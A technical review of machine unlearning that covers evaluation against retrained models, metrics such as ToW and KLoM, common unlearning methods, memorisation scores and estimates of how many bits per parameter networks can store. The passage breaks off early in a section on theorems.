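# How model size and dataset complexity affect the difficulty of unlearning a few training examples

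## What unlearning, memorisation and capacity mean and how they are measured

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of specific training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Most early work on the problem had a legal motive, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Under the European Union's data protection law, people can demand that a company erase their data, which it may already have used to train a neural network. Deleting the stored data does not change the network. Retraining on the remaining data would remove the deleted data's influence, but retraining a large network for every request is too expensive, so researchers look for cheaper ways to edit the existing network.

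Small networks trained on easy data often seem almost unchanged after unlearning. With larger networks and harder data, engineers tend to have to trade off accuracy, thorough forgetting and closeness to a retrained model. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) illustrates the contrast. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, one standard method removed a whole digit and left 99.2% accuracy on the other nine, against 99.5% for a retrained network. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, a method that scrambles labels left 58.8% accuracy, against 69.5% for retraining. The comparison is loose because the methods differ and the experiment removed whole classes instead of a few examples. Even on MNIST, a cruder method left one network still correct on about 15% of the removed digit's images.

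*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports similar results on harder images. In its experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, methods that keep test accuracy high often leave detectable traces of the deleted images, while more aggressive methods remove the traces but lower accuracy. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) hypothesises that fewer classes make unlearning easier because a retrained model is easier to approximate.

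Researchers disagree about how general the pattern is, and some find the reverse for size. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) varied the width of image classifiers from 2% of the standard width to the full width. The wide networks usually unlearned best, gaining a lot of privacy for a tolerable loss of accuracy. The narrow ones gained little privacy and lost little accuracy. Some of them had leaked little about their training data to begin with, so they may have seemed stable only because the method had little to remove. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters kept more of its general ability under unlearning than one with 7 billion. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) proves, for a two-layer network, that stronger memorisation can make forgetting easier.

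Memorisation may explain how model size and dataset complexity affect unlearning, since a network that never memorised an example already behaves much as if it had never seen it. Some results are contrary to this explanation, and whether it still holds depends a good deal on what "memorise", "forget" and "large" mean in each experiment.

### The retrained model as the standard

The full training set $D$ is split into the *forget set* $S$, which contains the examples to remove, and the *retain set* $D \setminus S$, which contains the rest. Running a training algorithm $A$ on $D$ produces the *original model* $A(D)$, and running it on the retain set alone produces the *retrained model* $A(D \setminus S)$. An unlearning method $U$ edits the original model to produce the *unlearned model* $U(A(D), S, D)$. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024)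 defines the aim as matching the retrained model with a fraction of the computation that retraining needs.

There is a complication in "match". Training is random: a seed fixes the initial weights and the order in which the examples arrive, and another seed gives slightly different weights. Two retrained models will disagree about some borderline images though neither ever saw the forget set. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model therefore mixes up the effect of unlearning with the luck of the seed. The proper standard is the whole distribution of models that retraining could have produced, and the formal definition compares two such distributions. A method achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

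$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

and

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta.$$

Under this definition, no outcome may be much more likely under one procedure than under the other. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 allows a relative difference of about 10%, and $\delta$ allows a small additional absolute difference. When both are zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is *exact*. For neural networks, every known exact method involves some retraining. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that splits the data into shards and trains a separate weak learner on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only the learners that were trained on the deleted data. If the forget set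 is scattered over all the shards, every learner must be retrained. All other unlearning is *approximate*, and for most approximate methods nobody knows the true $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

Researchers can still estimate $\varepsilon$ by trying to tell the two kinds of model apart. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, did this for a public competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove some users' photographs from a network that predicts age from faces. The organisers produced many unlearned and many retrained models from different seeds, recorded each model's confidence on each forget example, and looked for the rule that best separated the two groups. If that rule has a false positive rate FPR and a false negative rate FNR, the estimate is

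$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}.$$

With $\delta = 0$, a rule that errs 10% of the time in each direction gives $\log 9$, or about 2.2, while a rule no better than random guessing gives zero. The organisers kept the strongest rule for each example because a weak rule's failure would prove very little.

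If the retrained model is the standard, successful unlearning need not make the model wrong about the forget set. A network retrained without one ordinary photograph of a cat will still recognise the cat because it has learned from other cats, so the unlearned model should recognise it too. Triantafillou and colleagues propose the word "untraining" for this narrower aim of cancelling the effect of particular examples, and would keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Deleting a few training examples is untraining in their terms, though most of the literature still calls it unlearning.

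When the forget set is drawn at random, a model retrained without it should have nearly the same accuracy on the forget set as on the test data, because it has seen neither and both come from the same source. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of $2\exp(-2|S|t^2)$ on the probability that the two accuracies differ by $t$ or more, where $|S|$ is the number of forget examples. For 1,000 examples, a gap of five percentage points or more has a probability of at most about 1.3%. For 100 examples, the bound for the same gap is above 1, so it provides no constraint. With only a few deletions, one therefore has to retrain the model to find the right forget-set accuracy.

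### Utility, forgetting strength and similarity

Three quantities pull against each other in most experiments. Utility is how well the model still does its job, and researchers usually measure it as accuracy on the retain set and on test data. Forgetting strength is how far the model has lost the marks of having trained on the forget set. Similarity to retraining is how closely the unlearned model behaves like the retrained one. (Running time matters as well. Liu and colleagues treat privacy, utility and efficiency as a trilemma, and the competition capped each method at roughly 20% of the time that retraining takes.)

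Forgetting strength and similarity are different measures, although many papers merge them, and they give different results when a method forgets too aggressively. Alon and Dar tune every method separately for two goals. For *bias removal*, they want the error on the forget set to be as high as possible, because those examples taught the model something harmful. For *privacy*, they want the model's losses on the forget set to resemble its losses on unseen images from the same classes. The loss is the training penalty, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. A model that does far worse on the forget set than on those unseen images can therefore meet the bias-removal goal but not the privacy goal.

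The privacy goal is measured with a *membership inference attack*, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. The attack works because networks tend to have lower loss on examples they trained on. In Alon and Dar's version, a simple classifier receives loss values from the forget set and from an equal number of unseen test images of the same classes, and tries to tell them apart. Its accuracy should fall to 0.5, the level of random guessing. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) train a classifier to distinguish retain-set losses ("in training") from test-set losses ("not in training"), then apply it to the forget set. The score is the share of forget examples classified as "not in training", and the target is the retrained model's score, so scores from the two set-ups are not interchangeable.

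Both attacks are weak because they apply one rule to all examples, and hard images have a high loss whether or not the model trained on them. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) compares a baseline attack with U-LiRA, which builds a separate decision rule for each example. U-LiRA is much more effective than the baseline against every unlearning method in the study. A good score against a weak attack is therefore poor evidence that the model has forgotten anything, and most comparisons across model sizes rely on attacks that use one rule for all examples.

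To put utility and similarity into one number, Zhao and colleagues introduced the "tug-of-war" score, or ToW. Write $a(\theta, X)$ for the accuracy of model $\theta$ on a set $X$, and $\Delta a(X)$ for the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy on that set. Then

$$\text{ToW} = (1 - \Delta a(S)) \cdot (1 - \Delta a(D \setminus S)) \cdot (1 - \Delta a(D_{\text{test}})).$$

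The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means the unlearned model matches the retrained model's accuracy on each of the three sets. Suppose a retrained model gets 70% on the forget set, 99% on the retain set and 71% on test data, and an unlearned model gets 74%, 96% and 68%. The differences are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, so ToW is $0.96 \times 0.97 \times 0.97 \approx 0.90$. If stronger unlearning lowers forget accuracy to 40% and leaves the other two unchanged, the first factor becomes 0.70 and the score falls to 0.66. That is lower than the 0.70 an original model with accuracies of 99%, 99% and 72% would score without any unlearning.

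By the same arithmetic, ToW starts near 1 if the original model already resembles the retrained one, regardless of how good the unlearning method is. A variant, ToW-MIA, replaces forget-set accuracy with the membership score in the first factor and leaves the other two factors unchanged.

Because ToW relies on averages, it can't distinguish between two models that each get 70% of the forget set right but err on different examples. KLoM compares models example by example. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) computes it from 100 retrained models and 100 unlearned ones. For each example, it measures the margin by which each model favours the correct class over the alternatives, then sorts the margins into 20 bins to make one histogram for the retrained models and one for the unlearned models. KLoM is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms, a standard measure of how far apart two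 distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. I would trust KLoM over ToW where both are available, but few studies that vary model size have the compute to produce 200 models at every size.

### The unlearning methods

Six methods recur in the experiments. *Fine-tuning*, the simplest, continues training the original model on the retain set only. It relies on the tendency of networks to forget data they are no longer trained on. *L1-sparse* does the same but adds a penalty on the total size of the weights, which drives many of them towards zero and so prunes connections that aren't needed to fit the retained data. Neither method uses the forget set.

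*NegGrad+* trains the model to lower its loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. It minimises $\alpha L_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha) L_{\text{forget}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The earlier method NegGrad only raises the forget loss, which tends to badly damage the model. *SCRUB* keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trains a student to match the teacher's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set.

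*Random relabelling* gives each forget example a random label, then trains the model on these relabelled examples and the retain set together. *SalUn* (saliency unlearning) does the same but first finds the weights that most affect the loss on the forget set and freezes the rest.

Methods that raise the forget loss have no built-in stopping point. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues stress that the right time to stop is when the model behaves like the retrained model, which the user of an unlearning method does not have, and that this point seems to differ from example to example. Results for these methods depend heavily on tuning, so a fair comparison between a small and a large network has to tune each one separately.

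### Memorisation, capacity and training error

In everyday use a network "memorises" an example if it gets the example right during training. That is too generous, because it would count every easy image. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the definition that most unlearning studies now use. For example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the *memorisation score* is

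$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. If 98 of 100 networks trained with a photograph label it correctly, and 30 of 100 networks trained without it do, the score is 0.68. Feldman suggests 0.5 as one possible threshold for speaking of memorisation. An ordinary cat scores near zero. A cat that somebody has labelled "chair" scores near 1, because no network would call it a chair unless it had met that very example.

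The average score over a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy, so a network that does much better on its training data than on new data must have memorised a substantial part of the training data. In Feldman's theory, accurate learning requires memorisation when many kinds of example are rare.

Computing the score requires training many networks with and without each example, so researchers often use substitutes. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple confidence measure ranks examples in nearly the reverse order of their memorisation scores, with rank correlations between −0.79 and −0.91 across the networks and two datasets they tested. The measure is therefore good enough to sort examples into low, medium and high groups, but less suitable for estimating how strongly any one example is memorised.

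Capacity is the maximum amount of arbitrary information that a network can hold, whereas the memorisation score describes what the network did with one example. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines capacity as the maximum, over all datasets, of the information about the data that training leaves in the model. The paper estimates it by training models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so whatever a model stores must be memorised. The estimate for GPT-type language models is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

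Parameter count is only a rough measure of capacity. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers (the same broad family of network) trained on random labels, less than a quarter of the other figure. The tasks and training procedures differ, so I don't think the two numbers contradict each other. They do show that parameter count is a poor guide to storage unless the architecture and training stay the same. Within one family of networks, more parameters or greater width generally means more capacity, and most unlearning experiments vary size in that way.

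Training error is also a poor guide to how much a network has memorised. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Networks across a broad range of widths fitted the true labels, but fitting random labels required progressively wider networks as the training set grew. Two networks can therefore both reach zero training error, one by learning what cats look like and the other by storing each answer separately, and only the second holds much information specific to individual examples. Spare capacity does not force a network to memorise either. Song and Ye trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, and some models with ample room to store the whole training set learned the general rule straight away. Their explanation is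 that these models needed less training time to learn the rule than to memorise the table of answers.

Nevertheless, most studies use training error to sort networks by size. Alon and Dar call a network overparameterised if its training error is below 0.1% and underparameterised if it is above 10%. These labels depend on the dataset as well as the network, because a network wide enough to fit ten classes perfectly may fail to fit two hundred.

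Dataset complexity here means how much of a dataset's labelling cannot be predicted from its other examples. Random labels cannot be predicted at all, and storing them takes $n \log_2 V$ bits by Song and Ye's formula, where $n$ is the number of examples and $V$ the number of possible labels. With random labels, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would need about 166,000 bits and the 100,000 of Tiny ImageNet about 764,000. Real labels take fewer bits because a network can predict many of them from similar images, so it mostly has to store the labels of rare and mislabelled examples.

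## Why a model that memorises little has little to unlearn

The simplest unlearning request covers a single photograph. The *forget gap* is the original model's accuracy on the forget set minus the retrained model's accuracy on it. On one photograph, a single network scores either 0 or 1, but averaging over training seeds turns each accuracy into a probability, and the forget gap then equals the memorisation score. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, describe this score as an example's influence on itself. If the score is high, unlearning has a lot to change. If networks label the photograph correctly 98% of the time whether or not they trained on it, the score is zero, and Zhao and colleagues call unlearning in that case "unnecessary or trivial".

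### From one example to a random forget set

For a larger forget set $S$, the expected forget gap is an average over its members:

$$G(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\Big(\Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus S)}[f(x_i) = y_i]\Big).$$

If the forget set is drawn at random from the training data, the first term is on average the original model's training accuracy. The second is roughly the retrained model's test accuracy, as noted earlier, which should be close to the original model's because retraining leaves out only 500 of 50,000 images. So the expected forget gap is roughly the original model's training accuracy minus its test accuracy, known as the generalisation gap. Feldman's result about the average memorisation score follows from the same argument, applied to one deletion at a time.

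Linear classifiers in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) had memorised little, so they had little to unlearn. After retraining without a random 10% of the data, one classifier scored 72% on the deleted examples, 72% on test data and 74% on the examples it had kept. Another scored 73%, 73% and 74% on the same three sets. Deleting a tenth of the data lowered their accuracy on the deleted examples by only a point or two.

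The crudest membership inference attack guesses that an example was in the training set if the model labels it correctly, and that it wasn't otherwise. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) proves that this attack's advantage, its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, equals the generalisation gap.

Two hypothetical networks illustrate how this affects the scores. Each trains on 50,000 images and must then unlearn 500 of them, chosen at random. To keep the example simple, retraining leaves accuracy on the retain and test sets unchanged. The do-nothing baseline returns the original model unmodified. The last row describes a method that matches the retrained model's forget accuracy exactly but loses three points of accuracy on both the retain and test sets.

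| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 91% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Forget images the original model gets right | 455 | 500 |
| Forget images the retrained model gets right | 450 | 375 |
| ToW of doing nothing | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| ToW of the method with three-point losses | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Almost any intervention on the small network scores worse than leaving the model alone, while the same intervention clearly improves the large one. Engineers working on the large network then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for that improvement. This trade-off between accuracy and forgetting appears only when the model has something to unlearn. Zhao and colleagues found that the original model scores well on forget sets with low memorisation and very poorly on those with high memorisation.

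A large gap between training and test accuracy needs both a network with room to memorise and data it cannot predict. A large network on easy data might score 100% on training images and 99% on test images. A small network on hard data might score 41% and 40%. The gap is one point in both cases, so on this account size and dataset complexity should matter mostly in combination.

For some training algorithms, keeping the original model can count as exact unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021) call an algorithm $\rho$-TV-stable if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any set of resulting models by at most $\rho$. No example can then have a memorisation score above $\rho$, because the models that label it correctly are one such set. Their method records the original training run and, at each deletion, checks whether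 that run can be accepted as a run on the reduced data. It retrains only when the check fails, which happens for about a fraction $\rho$ of requests. The accuracy guarantee covers convex problems such as logistic regression. For neural networks the unlearning is still exact, but deleting an outlier that strongly influenced the weights is more likely to require retraining.

### When the gap is smaller than the noise

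The small network's one-point gap is five images out of 500, and chance alone produces differences of that size. For an accuracy near 90%, the standard error on 500 randomly drawn images is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 500}$, or about 1.3 points. Testing the original and retrained models on separate sets of 500 would give a standard error of about 1.9 points for the difference between them. Testing both on the same 500 images reduces this error, because unusually hard images then lower both accuracies.

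Accuracy still varies with the training seed. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.149 points on the 10,000 test images. Errors on different images were nearly independent. For instance, 36.2% of the networks got one image right, 60.7% got another right, and 21.8% got both right, almost exactly the product of the two rates. Independent errors average out over many images, so with 500 images the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{20}$ times as large, about 0.67 points.

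That network was more accurate than the invented one. For two-class problems, Jordan derives a variance of roughly the error rate divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of test images. At 10% error and 500 images, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point.

The difference between one original and one retrained model varies more than either alone, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ if the seeds are independent. On these figures, its standard deviation is between 0.9 and 1.4 points. The figures come from test images, and a network's answers on its own training images may vary less. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take roughly 20 to 50 pairs of models. Short training adds to the variation. Networks that Jordan trained for only four passes through the data differed in real quality by about half a point, and a larger test set would not remove that difference.

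If a small network looks unchanged after unlearning, there may have been nothing measurable to remove. A method that did nothing and one that worked perfectly would both have forget accuracy within the noise around the retrained model's, so we couldn't use this measure to distinguish them. The same noise hardly matters when the original and retrained models differ by 25 points.

### Selected examples and duplicates

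The generalisation gap is an average, so a gap of one point can hide large differences between images. Across 50,000 training images, it means the memorisation scores add up to about 500. That total might be spread thinly over the whole dataset, or it might come from 500 images with a score of 1 each. In the second case, a random forget set of 500 would contain about five of those images. A request to delete exactly those 500 would produce a forget gap near 100 points, and leaving the model unchanged would score close to zero. Real requests may well favour highly memorised images. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) note in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that the people whose data is most exposed may be the most likely to ask for its removal.

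Duplicates cause a different problem, because their memorisation scores can be low even when the forget gap is large. Suppose the training data contains two copies of a cat photograph, both labelled "chair". The network can learn the label from either copy, so each has a memorisation score near 0, but the forget gap is near 1 because removing both leaves nothing to support the label. Each score compares the original model with one trained without that example alone, whereas $G(S)$ uses a model trained without the whole forget set. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) avoids this mismatch by defining each example's memorisation relative to a model trained without the whole forget set.

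Feldman and Zhang's method for estimating memorisation happens to capture part of the effect. To avoid retraining for each example, they trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and compared the networks that had a given image with those that did not. For each copy of the mislabelled cat, the other copy is missing from about 30% of the subsets, so each would get an estimated score of about 0.3.

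Carlini and colleagues measured how much duplicates hide training images from membership inference attacks. They used CIFAR-10, where software flagged 5,275 duplicates among the 50,000 training images. For the five images whose exposure rose most after deduplication, removing one or two duplicates raised a strong attack's advantage by 42 percentage points on average. Other images can also hide an example. For ten images on which the attack's advantage was only about 2 points, removing the 25 other images that most affected each one's exposure raised the average advantage to 14 points. The researchers warn that a model owner could wrongly conclude from a failed attack that an example needs no unlearning, when later deletions could expose it.

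Adding up the effects of removing single examples can understate the effect of removing them together, by an amount that depends on the data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training examples from logistic regression models and compared the real effect with an estimate that, for test predictions, is the sum of the estimated effects of single examples. The estimates ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but tended to be too small. In the worst case, stability offers little protection against large requests, because Ullah and colleagues' bound adds up over deletions. With $\rho = 0.001$, removing 500 examples at once could shift the probabilities by as much as 0.5.

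If only one of two copies is deleted, a retrained model behaves as before, so the standard of matching a retrained model requires no change. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to this standard in *Forgetting Similar Samples*. They built datasets with slightly altered copies of images and paraphrases of questions, and found that copies left in the retain set can preserve the deleted example's influence, even after retraining from scratch. A person who wants a photograph forgotten has good reason to care about its near-copies, but then the forget set has to include them.

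### What accuracy leaves out

Two models can predict the same labels with different confidence. Suppose the original model gives the correct label, "cat", a probability of 99.9% and the retrained model gives it 80%. Both are right, so the forget gap is zero, but their losses are 0.001 and 0.22, and an attack that uses loss may exploit the difference. Yeom and colleagues prove that a model can leak information about its training data even when its generalisation gap is small. They add secretly coded examples to the training data, so that anyone with the key can tell which examples the model trained on, while its ordinary predictions hardly change.

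That model leaks by design, but ordinarily trained models can also leak more as they get larger. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) prove in *Parameters or Privacy* that vulnerability to membership inference increases with the number of parameters in overparameterised linear regression on Gaussian data, even though heavily overparameterised models can generalise well.

The forget gap also does not measure how a deleted example affected predictions on other images. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on one test image. Removing such a training image should also change the prediction on the paired test image, but a single test image barely affects the average test accuracy used to compute ToW.

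Internal features can also survive a large drop in accuracy. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), a linear classifier trained on a network's internal features could still recognise classes that the network was supposed to have forgotten. After random relabelling, it classified 92.5% of their images correctly in one setting, compared with 94.0% for the original model. A network that never trained on those classes might also have features that separate them, so the high score alone does not prove that unlearning failed.

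When a network is overparameterised, a perfect fit to the retained data does not show whether it has unlearned the removed examples. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) points out that many different models fit the retained data perfectly, and the original model may already be one of them. If it is, the gradient of the retain loss is zero, so it gives methods that rely on it no direction for updating the model. The paper proposes a stricter target, the least complex model that fits the retained data.

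A large forget gap means that many answers must change, but the changes may be easy to make. The large network in the example has to lose 125 correct answers. If each depends on its own small region of the input space, a method may be able to alter those regions and leave the rest alone. Alon and Dar measured how unlearning changes a network's decisions near the deleted images and further away, and they attribute the success of wide networks to such local edits. A narrow network with a gap of five points might have to move a boundary on which hundreds of retained images depend. Extra capacity can therefore increase the amount to unlearn while making each change easier, and the forget gap measures only the amount, not the difficulty of each change.

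## How much data a network of a given size can store

How much a network has to unlearn depends partly on how much it could store about individual examples. Storage is hard to measure with ordinary data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a language model that correctly gives the value of $2^{100}$. It may have stored the answer from its training text or learned to multiply. Random data removes this ambiguity because it has no pattern to learn.

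Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made this test famous in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the labels on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with random ones and trained five standard classifiers without changing the training settings. Three of the five fitted every random label and the other two fitted more than 99%, while accuracy on test images stayed near 10%, about what guessing would achieve. On ImageNet, a bigger network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

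These networks had enough capacity to store the labels, but the experiment did not measure their limit. The smallest had about 1.2 million parameters and the labels carry about 166,000 bits, so it needed to store only about 0.14 bits per parameter. Finding the limit requires adding data until the amount the network stores stops increasing.

### Random text and synthetic facts

Morris and colleagues did this with language models. They trained on sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and predicts, and drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. For $N$ sequences of $S$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, the amount stored is

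$$NS\log_2 V + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(x_i),$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to sequence $x_i$. A model that has learned nothing gives each token a probability of 1/2,048 and scores zero. A model that predicts every token with certainty scores the full $NS\log_2 V$.

The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and each trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences. Each model completely stored datasets that fit within its capacity. For larger datasets, the amount stored levelled off at a total roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which gives the estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the networks used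 little of the extra precision for storage.

All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most. Networks trained on the largest datasets stored less than those trained on smaller ones. With eight million sequences, each appeared only about 256 times in a million steps, and the researchers expect that longer training would have eliminated the difference.

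A model trained on real text can learn the language as well as memorise particular texts, so the team measured *unintended memorisation*, the information a model holds about a particular text beyond what a reference model could predict. It rose with the size of the dataset until the data filled the model's capacity, then fell. Loss on new text got worse as the dataset approached capacity and improved beyond it. The paper suggests this may happen because a model without room for each text separately has to store what the texts have in common. Some of the fall may come from using a stronger model as the reference, since a text counts as memorised only where the smaller model predicts it better than the reference does.

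In the same experiments, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the success of a membership inference attack from the ratio of capacity to dataset size, then tested the formula on larger models. Against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack scored 0.96 after training on 19 million texts and 0.55 after training on 171 million, where guessing scores 0.5. The attack applies a single loss threshold to all texts, so a stronger one might still succeed on the larger dataset. Even so, a network of a given size seems to memorise less about the average text when it trains on more texts, although texts full of rare words can remain strongly memorised.

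Models store fewer bits per parameter when trained on facts than when trained on random tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, choosing birth dates, universities and employers at random and writing them into English sentences. They counted only the bits needed to specify the facts. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

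A network's capacity for one part of its training data can be far below its total capacity, because the other data takes up some of it. When the training data had seven parts junk text to one part useful text, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that the number of facts a model stores grows linearly with its size, and that storage levels off after about 1,000 passes through the data. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did not score detectably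 higher than older ones of the same size. The test does not measure storage in bits, but the results suggest that size still limits how many facts a model can store, despite better training methods.

### Why the estimates differ

The most useful evidence on what affects these figures comes from LoRA adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen language model. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on the same kind of random sequences that Morris and colleagues used. Adapters on a small base model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, while the same model stored 3.95 when all its weights were trained.

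| Study | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random token sequences | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random token sequences | 2.0–3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts in English sentences | 2 (1,000 exposures), 1 (100 exposures) |
| Song and Ye | One random label per random input | 0.785 |

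Training time accounts for some of the spread. Readings after 16,000 steps were 14% to 34% below those after 256,000. Capacity also depends on where the weights are. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, those in the layers that process each token separately stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while those in the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, stored 2.03.

A low measured capacity can be misleading. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The network's output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%, so the adapter could not make confident predictions. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that scaled the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

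Song and Ye measured their 0.785 bits per parameter under conditions that would tend to reduce storage. Their networks had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters and trained for at most about 95,000 steps. Training also used dropout, which switches off random units, and strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Weight decay alone can prevent memorisation. AlexNet, one of the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested, failed to learn random labels when weight decay was on.

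The tasks also differ. Song and Ye's networks read four random tokens and produced one label worth about 6.8 bits. The networks had to tell the inputs apart to find the right label, but only the label counted towards the score, whereas every token counted in the experiments on random text. No comparison here isolates these causes, so it is unclear how much of the gap each explains.

Song and Ye also found that memorising gets much slower as a network fills up. The number of passes needed to reach 99% training accuracy was about $12.07\,e^{11.11f}$, where $f$ is the size of the random dataset in bits divided by the network's estimated capacity. Data that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and data that fills half takes about 3,100. By this formula, 100 passes are enough to memorise only about a fifth of the capacity. The practical limit in ordinary training may therefore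 be well below the measured capacity.

### Image classifiers

Attri and Guth ran the closest equivalent test on convolutional networks, the image models used in most unlearning experiments. They trained networks of eight widths on subsets of CIFAR-10 ranging from 3,125 to 50,000 images, stopping each run when the network fitted every label or after 100 passes through the data. With random labels, the width needed to fit every label grew roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of images, so doubling the data required about 32% more width.

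That is close to what we would expect if each parameter stored a constant number of bits. The parameter count of these networks grows roughly as the square of the width, so doubling the storage should require about 41% more width. The paper gives no estimate in bits per parameter, and the limit of 100 passes may have stopped some networks before they reached capacity. The results also come from only one network per configuration.

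*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also links greater width to greater capacity. An extra output branch was trained to predict random labels from the features of a network that was learning the true labels of 10,000 CIFAR-100 images. Across widths, the branch's accuracy correlated strongly with how well the same type of network fitted random labels when the whole network was trained on them.

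Attri and Guth found that a classifier with nearly ten million parameters needed fewer passes over a larger dataset to learn its labels, even though the labels were random and had nothing in common. Their fitted curve gives about 59 passes to learn 95% of the labels of 3,125 images, and about 36 for 50,000 images. Part of the reason may be that each pass over a larger dataset contains more weight updates, but the number of passes still fell when they kept the updates per pass roughly constant. The network was far below its storage capacity, so the result does not contradict the slowdown that Song and Ye measured. It suggests that a network does not store each label separately, which could make it harder to remove one without disturbing others.

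### What the theorems add

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can produce any labelling of $n$ inputs with $d$ numbers each, if its weights are chosen perfectly. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters.

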